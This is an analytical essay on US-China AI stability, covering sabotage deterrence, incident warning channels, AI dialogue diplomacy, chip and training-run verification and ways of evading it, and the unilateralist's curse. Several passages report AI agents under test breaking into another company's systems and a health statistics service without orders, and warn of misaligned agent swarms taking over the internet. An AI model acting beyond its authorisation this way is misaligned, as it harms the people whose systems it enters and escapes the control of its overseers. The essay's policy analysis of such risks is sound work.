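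A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, drew the line at using thousands of AIs to fully automate AI research. The defender argued that this would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers calls such automation "intelligence recursion" and considers it the most plausible route to dominance, because it could turn today's lead of a few months into a much larger one. That answers Wildeford and Delaney's point that the small gap between the United States and China makes domination unlikely.

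Complete automation of AI research is a sensible place to draw a line, but outsiders would have trouble seeing anyone cross it. Satellite images could not show whether a lab that already uses AI to write most of its code, as MiniMax does, had automated its research completely. Because labs use their best models internally before releasing them, much of a months-long recursion of AI improving AI could be over before it showed in a company's products. A rival would probably need spies or malware inside the lab to detect it. If the lab found the malware, it could not be sure whether the rival meant to watch the project or destroy it.

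The threatening state would also have to cope with false alarms. Suppose it watches 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. Its analysts recognise 90% of the real bids and mistake 5% of the other projects for bids. They raise 67 alarms, and 49 of them, or 73%, are false. If the state sabotaged a project after every alarm, it would mostly attack projects that were not bids for dominance. It could wait for stronger evidence, but then it would miss more of the real bids.

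Two governments might also understand the line differently. If human researchers still approve every experiment, the US government may call the work AI-assisted while the Chinese government calls it automated. An American lab could then cross China's line without anyone in the US government realising it.

*Refining MAIM*, by Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal assumed there is a level of progress that others can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM also needs such a level, but it has no agreement defining it. Its defenders suggest that governments could clarify where they draw the line through talks. That would help, but two governments that could agree on an exact line and a way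 to check it would already have most of what they need for a treaty.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A threat to sabotage AI also has to be believable, and the state making it could suffer badly if it followed through. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage. If the Americans were wrong, they would continue developing AI until China attacked.

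Wildeford and Delaney also argued that governments see training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as unacceptable. Iran weakened the norm against such attacks in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran did so during an existing conflict with the United States, which is different from starting a conflict over a training run.

The attack might achieve little, because engineers could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Mueller adds that the attacks a state can most easily deny are often small and have limited effects. A threat to retaliate in kind would not necessarily prevent them either. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent, Mueller argues with reference to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*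 (2025), a commentary on MAIM. He also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project. It might prefer to let the Americans get there first and steal the results, in which case sabotage would work against its plans.

MAIM's defenders and critics disagree most directly about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney wants states to keep their projects vulnerable, for example by concentrating their chips in known places. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, so that an attack on a country's AI industry would accomplish less. In the earlier example, cutting an attack's chance of success from 50% to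 20% lowers its value from 10 points to 4.

Resilience is expensive, and a rival that sees a project becoming harder to stop might attack before the protections are in place. It also leaves the AI race running, whereas MAIM is meant to slow it. But spare data centres and backup power give a country little extra ability to attack, and they protect it even if governments cannot agree on what should trigger sabotage. Resilience is therefore the safer choice while governments remain so unsure of what their rivals are doing.

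### Accidents that look like attacks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without orders. The episode stayed between the companies and their own authorities, but it might have looked very different if the target had been in China.

Engineers at the Chinese company would have found intruders working together faster than any human team could, and traced them to an American AI developer. Officials in Beijing would have had several possible explanations. The US government might have ordered the attack, the developer might have been stealing trade secrets, or the agents might have acted on their own. Another country might also have imitated the developer's methods to start a quarrel. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could copy another state's coding style and patterns of communication.

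A denial from Washington would have been weak evidence, because American officials could have issued one whether or not it was true. They might not even have known the truth, since the company held the records. Chinese officials who thought of America as centralised would also have found it hard to believe that a leading American company had simply lost track of its software.

Handing over the agents' full records would be more convincing, because a guilty government would expose its own operation. Suppose that after an accident the Americans would release the records 60% of the time, and that trade secrets or lawsuits would prevent it the rest of the time. After a deliberate attack, they would release doctored records 5% of the time. If Chinese officials initially thought there was a 10% chance of an accident, receiving the records would raise their estimate to 57%. If they had started at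 50%, it would rise to 92%. The records might therefore reassure the second group, while the first would still see a 43% chance of a deliberate attack.

A policy of deterrence by sabotage would make the suspicion worse. If both countries had threatened to disable each other's AI projects with cyberattacks, officials would expect a real attack to begin with intruders inside an AI company. They would also have to wonder whether failures with no visible intruder were sabotage. When a training run collapses, the cause is often a fault in the lab's own software, but a lab that expects sabotage may blame its rival. Fearon sees one benefit in this kind of doubt, because commanders who cannot trust their own systems may be more reluctant to start a complex military operation.

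RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to assess what the attack meant for American security and recommend a response to the president. RAND ran the exercise four times and found that identifying who was responsible was a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. The exercise provides limited evidence about misperception between states because everyone played an American official. A team in Beijing would have started with different suspicions and had less access to company records.

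Governments could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a deliberate attack as an accident. AI agents are now known to have broken into a company without orders, so a state that sabotages a foreign lab can blame a runaway agent, and some people will believe it. Better methods of tracing attacks, which Mueller considers clearly desirable, would help governments avoid both mistakes. A quick way for the two governments to tell each other about accidents would also help. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI.

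A mistaken alarm would probably not start a war by itself. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident, because leaders have to decide to fight. Chinese officials who misread a break-in could wait for more evidence before retaliating. They would be least willing to wait if they thought the intruders were about to disable their military communications, or if the break-in came during a confrontation over Taiwan.

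## Talks, warning channels and verification

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. CNN first reported this in September, and Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells it. Analysts at the US special operations command had used the chatbot to study the ship, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

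If the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that this was an error. Governments can prepare for such moments by talking beforehand and setting up a channel for warnings. Verification is stronger than either, because it lets one government check what the other tells it.

### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Talks are best at clearing up misunderstandings that neither side wants. A single meeting could reveal, for example, that two governments disagree about when AI research counts as automated. Talks help much less with anything a government has reason to lie about, such as the strength of an unreleased model.

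The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in California. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Biden and Xi made more progress that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised this, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. The statement could ease one fear, that the other side might let a machine launch its missiles. But it required no concessions from either leader and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems.

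At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed a regular AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" at the summit. Liu (2026) compares their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concludes that they did not mean the same thing by the term.

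According to a Reuters report relayed by 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), the talks that followed in September were the first formal ones devoted to AI in Trump's second term. Shortly before the talks, on 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China called the accusation groundless but still sent its delegation. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

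Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held the dialogue as part of their trade talks. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda. That probably made the meeting easier to hold, but Beijing relies heavily on those controls to judge Washington's intentions, so the disagreement over them was one of those that most needed explaining.

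Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the warning channel in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
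| Warning channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI". Either China accepted the American term in private but did not use it in public, or the White House mistook a polite response for agreement.

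The difference could matter in an emergency. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" to mean only accidents with AI far beyond human ability might see no duty to report one with an ordinary model, and Washington might later accuse China of hiding it. This is not very likely, because the Chinese text covers AI in general, and a shared glossary agreed in talks would remove the risk.

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

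On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three accounts of what they agreed about AI soon appeared.

The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it lists no agreement on AI. It says Trump wanted to cooperate on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", which a Chinese reader could take as an offer to build superintelligence together. According to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety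 rules jointly. Bessent made the narrower claim that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

Even Bessent's version is unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major military actions", which would leave out a single drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The cargo ship episode also suggests that the understanding requires too little, because humans took part at every stage of that operation and most of them believed the chatbot.

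It is unclear whether the separate session planned for November took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date or say who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. As of 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the leaders' meeting as the exchange. But that meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it cannot have settled much about AI incidents. By early December neither government had announced the result of any separate session.

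The United States and China kept talking despite an accusation of theft and new chip restrictions. This is some evidence that both want the dialogue, but weak evidence of restraint, because a government that was racing would also give up little by talking. The next chance to settle details is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami.

### What a warning channel has to settle

A warning channel lets one government tell another what happened when something has gone wrong, before the other government draws its own conclusion. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, classify hotlines and incident sharing as confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce hostility and make states more predictable to each other. Such measures are often voluntary, so rivals can start small and add firmer rules later.

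Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok quote, points out that the two countries can set up a channel before they trust each other, as long as they accept that an accident could hurt both. He wants them to name points of contact, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. Older agreements contain examples of such details.

| Question | How earlier agreements answered it | AI channel, early December 2026 |
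|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union listed nuclear accidents and unidentified objects on warning systems | "Serious" incidents, not defined in public |
| How soon must a state report? | In 1986 European states, the United States and Canada agreed to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead | "Swiftly", with no time limit |
| Who answers? | From 1988 American and Soviet centres had staff on duty around the clock | Not stated |
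| What must a state share? | Under a 1988 agreement, the date, launch area and target area of long-range missile tests | Not stated |
| What happens next? | Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to go over incidents at sea | Not stated |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) confirms most of these gaps. Huxiu adds that the two sides disagree about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, because China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, also calls for a rule for what happens if a state fails to report. Its list suggests that people close to the Chinese negotiators know about these gaps.

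The threshold for reporting incidents is hard to set because a report protects the other country but also gives information away. During a test in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed. If states had to tell each other only about incidents that caused harm, Washington could have kept quiet, and Beijing would have missed an early sign that American models were escaping their tests. But if states had to report every escape, each report would reveal to the rival something about the strength of an unreleased model and the weakness of a lab's security.

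Governments also cannot report what their companies haven't told them. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, says companies' involvement is a key element the plan still lacks. This gap could make the channel harmful, because once it exists, a government that stays silent starts to look guilty.

Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to send a notice after 90% of accidents, and a false notice to cover up 20% of attacks. Receiving a notice would raise their belief in an accident to 82%, and hearing nothing would lower it to 11%. But if American companies are slow to tell their own government, and Washington therefore sends notices after only 60% of accidents, silence should lower that belief only to 33%. Officials who still expected 90% would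 be much too sure that the break-in was an attack.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the scene were only going to investigate. Soviet leaders could not check this at once, but the message was plausible and arrived in time.

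China has a poorer record of answering calls during crises. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 Chinese officials left American calls unanswered for hours after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan island. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

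These refusals could mean that China uses communication as a bargaining tool, or that no Chinese official wants to pick up the phone before the leadership has decided what to say. A clearer protocol would help with the second problem but not the first. It might help a little with both if a duty officer were told in advance to accept any message but did not have to reply.

Some calls between rival states have corrected misperceptions. In October 2020, intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, so General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that none was coming. False beliefs about intentions are the hardest kind to correct by phone, but it probably helped that the two men had known each other for years and that no attack followed.

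A message can reach a country without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a research rocket off Norway and feared it was a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed this on to the operators. With AI, the people who need the warning may be engineers at a power company or a bank, so an office that can only alert ministers would be too slow.

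The American and Soviet hotline operators sent each other test messages every hour, which kept the equipment working and the staff in practice. The AI channel would benefit from the same routine. It could deliver an American explanation of an accident within minutes, but it could not prove that the explanation was true, so Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

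If the two governments agreed to forbid training runs above a certain size until they had better safety methods, each would want to check that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could eventually do this with six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet or remain untested against a determined opponent.

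Inspectors would start with the chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Comparing the number made with the number declared would reveal missing chips. The method is largely bookkeeping and needs little new technology, but it does require access to factories in China as well as Taiwan. It is also less reliable for chips sold before the counting began. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

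A count that missed 5% of a million chips could miss enough to train a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, 50,000 hidden H100s would take about 58 days to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Jared Kaplan's December post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

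Inspectors could also use chips' response times to check where they are. An inspector sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key and putting it in another device. This is one of the more developed methods. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The method would not work on chips that have no such key, which includes most older ones.

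Inspections of data centres would show whether the declared chips are there, and inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a state has secretly moved 1% of the chips out of a large data centre, a random check of 300 positions has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Inspectors could also look at the cables, because a data centre is much less useful for large training runs without very fast connections between thousands of chips. Arms inspectors have done comparable work for decades, so the main obstacle is that neither government has the other's permission to inspect.

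Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. A hidden data centre with 50,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts. Satellites could detect its heat and power lines, but that much power is also normal for a large factory. A state could disguise the site, split the chips among smaller sites or rent computing abroad. Splitting the chips slows training, but researchers keep finding ways to train models across distant sites, so this obstacle to hiding them is getting weaker.

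### Checking what a lab has trained

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that many later proposals build on. During a training run, each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later hand over a full account of the run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and check whether they got the same results and whether the fingerprints matched.

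Sampling works here as it does for chips. If the developer has faked 1% of a run made up of 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of exposing the fraud and takes about 3% of the original computing. The developer must also account for all the time its chips were busy, because it could otherwise declare one run honestly and hide another.

This method could in principle detect an undeclared run, or a declared run that was larger than the developer admitted, but it is far from ready for use. The same calculation can give slightly different answers on two chips, so inspectors have to distinguish harmless differences from fraud. The method also needs chips that keep reliable records, and a chip's owner has unlimited time to tamper with it.

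Changes in training have made verification harder. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers that a program then scores, which from outside looks a lot like a model answering customers. A lab could declare that its chips were serving users while it used some of them to improve a model. Checks that cover only pretraining would miss this, as would a limit based on pretraining loss, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist prefers.

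A researcher inside a secret project can reveal its purpose, which chip records can't show. States could give researchers legal protection and let foreign inspectors interview them in private, neither of which requires new technology. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 92%. If each has only a 0.01% chance, it is 5%.

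The lower figure may be closer to the truth in an authoritarian state. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its secret biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, for about 15 years before a senior insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Most of its employees probably knew only their own part of the work. Insiders can also create misperceptions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

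These methods are more convincing together. If each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, and they worked independently, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. But a state that used undeclared chips for the project would escape the three layers that depend on chips. Only the three that depend on people would remain, and the chance would fall to 78%. Finding undeclared chips is therefore the most important problem to solve.

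Even perfect verification would correct only some misperceptions. It could show Washington that China had kept a promise about large training runs, but not whether China meant to keep it next year or how much its researchers had learned about training good models with less computing power.

### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when limits would save both sides money, because inspections that show a state is keeping its promise also show its rival where the state is weak. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to reassure the rival without revealing enough to help it attack.

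Suppose each visit has a 30% chance of catching a cheat, and the rival will not sign unless the total chance is at least 80%. Four visits give 76% and five give 83%, so the rival needs five. Suppose also that the host loses 5 points of security with each visit and will accept a loss of up to 20. It will allow only four visits, so there is no deal, even though both states are sincere and would be better off with one. If the inspectors could do the same work at a loss of 3 points a visit, both states would accept five visits.

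Coe and Vaynman draw part of their evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but obstructed the United Nations inspectors who could have confirmed it. Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors would help the United States find and kill him. His fear had some basis, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had the weapons, and invaded in 2003.

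AI sharpens the conflict between verification and secrecy because an inspector could steal a model by copying its file, which is not possible with a missile. Inspectors might also learn research methods that would let their own country catch up. A list of data centres would help a state planning sabotage, so proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to attack them make honest declarations more dangerous.

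Monitoring through chips has already caused this kind of suspicion. In 2025, American lawmakers proposed that advanced chips report their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold to China contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. But a chip that can report its location to an American company might also be able to report other things, and Chinese officials cannot easily rule this out.

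Nuclear inspectors have worked on a partial solution called an information barrier. A sealed machine measures a warhead and shows only a green or red light, so the inspectors learn whether the object is what the host claims but not how it works. For AI, the equivalent would be a closed computer that repeats part of a training run, reports whether the run broke the rules and then erases everything.

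The host fears that a verification machine will secretly record its AI model, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the machine to report compliance. The two countries could build many identical machines together, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and use the rest. Physicists have tested this idea with nuclear equipment, but a reliable version for AI could take years because AI computers contain chips with billions of parts, made in factories that one side may distrust.

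The conflict is also uneven because the leading state has more secrets to lose and the state behind has more to gain from seeing them. Washington would probably object to inspections that exposed its models, while Beijing would probably object to inspections that exposed its data centres to a country with better cyber weapons. The two states could more easily start with facts that satellites and trade records already partly reveal, such as the number of chips at a site, because confirming them gives away little new information.

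### Safety research between rivals

Joint research could require less trust than inspections, because scientists can choose a topic that exposes no secrets. Shoker and colleagues argue that rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research private, because the two are separate. In their example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. AI firms have often published their safety tests for this reason.

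Some AI safety research, such as a method for tracing where a fake video came from, would give a rival's army little advantage. A method for making models more obedient would give it more. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weigh the risks of leaking secrets and speeding up harmful capabilities, and find that verification tools and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Rivals also have a reason to build inspection devices together, because each would refuse to rely on a device the other had built alone.

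The countries should also be able to exchange methods for testing models before release, as Bessent proposed. They could agree on how to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack while keeping the questions secret, since a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to fail. Officials who had used the same methods would be less likely to disagree about what a score means. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, likewise suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder them.

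Some tests need no cooperation. British and American government evaluators could test Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026 without China's permission because Moonshot had released the model for anyone to download. Such tests correct beliefs only about released models, and they will become rarer if Chinese firms start keeping their best models private.

Joint research can still end when relations between states worsen. From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together on guarding and tracking nuclear material. The exchange ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The accusations of distillation could likewise end joint work on AI, whether or not that work revealed any secrets.

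Joint research, where it survives, may correct misjudgments about how seriously a rival takes the dangers of AI, something inspectors cannot check. A government that underrates its rival's concern will expect that rival to race. Scientists who work together on the dangers learn what their counterparts really think and can report it at home, although a worried scientist in Beijing or San Francisco may have little influence on the leaders who decide.

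## Why one state or one firm cannot govern AI alone

Talks, inspections and joint research all need a rival's consent, so a government might prefer a plan that doesn't. It could regulate its own companies, try to stay ahead of everyone else, or trust the firms that build AI to be careful. The argument that none of these is enough has four premises:

- the worst harms from AI can cross borders;
- several states and firms can build frontier AI or copy it;
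- restraint that others cannot see does not reassure them;
- a state or firm that governs alone has to judge its rivals, and its own safety, from partial information that often comes from interested people.

If these claims are true, a state that controls every lab on its own territory can still suffer a disaster that begins elsewhere, and its caution may not make anyone else more careful. The argument applies only to frontier AI. A country can deal with many other problems by itself, such as biased hiring software.

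### Testing the premises

AI accidents have already crossed borders, as when an American model under test entered an Australian health statistics service. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely. His timing is a guess, and he has a commercial interest in AI. But even if the threat is much smaller, one state or firm cannot govern AI alone, because a cyberattack can spread from any country.

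Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could have afforded a frontier training run, and for now only a handful of labs, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can reach the frontier. But anyone with enough chips can run a publicly released model like Kimi K3. Many actors may therefore be able to repeat a dangerous step some months after one of the few leading labs takes it.

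Some recent evidence supports the premise about unseen restraint. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the leading labs to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The American mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, was just as suspicious and did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

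Both were judging a proposal in which Anthropic offered to slow down only if its competitors verifiably did too. An actual slowdown would be better evidence of the company's intentions, but people who took the proposal for marketing would be unlikely to believe in a slowdown that outsiders couldn't observe.

The last premise is easiest to see with firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Amodei has made a similar point, saying he found it "somewhat awkward" to name AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

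A government that has promised to win a race also has a stake in how it judges its own country's models, because it would like to believe they are safe. It also gets much of its information from the firms. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI firms signed a safety accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

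Anthropic has begun to let in outside evaluators with the same access as an employee. Such evaluators would give the US government a less partial view, but the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to trust an American evaluator.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

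Suppose five labs are each considering whether to let an AI system direct its own training, and doing so would be unsafe. Each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe and going ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. With two labs it would be 19%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

No lab in this example is reckless, and each is right nine times out of ten, but the group still takes an unsafe step in two cases out of five. A different decision rule would change this result greatly. The table assumes that each lab also misjudges a safe step as unsafe 10% of the time.

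| Rule | An unsafe step goes ahead | A safe step does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one lab can proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto would therefore block a lot of useful work, while a majority vote would make both errors rare. The real figures would differ because labs read the same papers and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always made the same mistake, voting would not help, because an unsafe step would go ahead 10% of the time under any of the rules.

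Misperception makes the curse worse. A lab that suspects a step is unsafe may take it anyway because it expects another lab to do so. If it puts that chance at 80%, it expects its own restraint to prevent the harm only one time in five. In the example, the true chance that at least one of the other four labs goes ahead is 34%, so the lab would be abandoning restraint far too readily.

Physicists faced a version of this problem in early 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish evidence that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, because he feared Germany would use it. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, other physicists followed, and German scientists soon alerted their government.

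Rendall and colleagues also describe a helpful counterpart to the curse. If one state works out how to align AI and shares the method, others will probably adopt it, because no state wants its rival to lose control. They compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. One actor can therefore make everyone safer by sharing a discovery, even if it has no way to make all the others wait.

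### The case for winning a lead

A state could escape the curse by getting so far ahead that nobody else's decisions matter for a while. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Rendall and colleagues quote his view that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to do extra work on alignment when AI was improving fastest. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

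The idea has advantages. It needs no inspectors and works even against a rival that would cheat on any agreement. Armstrong's model of the race also supports it, because in that model a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution. A state that slowed down without a lead might let someone less careful take the decisive step. A rival that knows it is losing may also accept terms it would refuse as an equal.

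In 2024, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". By September 2026, he was calling for a limited slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety while keeping US export controls.

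A government that follows this advice needs to know how long its lead is. Suppose it is *L* months ahead and its rival keeps going at full speed. If the government stops completely, it gains *L* months for safety work before the rival catches up. If it moves at half speed, the rival needs 2*L* months to catch up, but the government makes *L* months' worth of progress in that time, so it again gains only *L* months for safety work. It cannot gain more time than its lead, however it spreads the slowdown.

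This creates a problem for Amodei's own plan. He thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Most estimates of China's overall lag are between seven and nine months, and the American labs' unreleased models might add three more. Even if the United States slowed down until China caught up, it would probably gain less than a year. It could get the rest only if China slowed down too.

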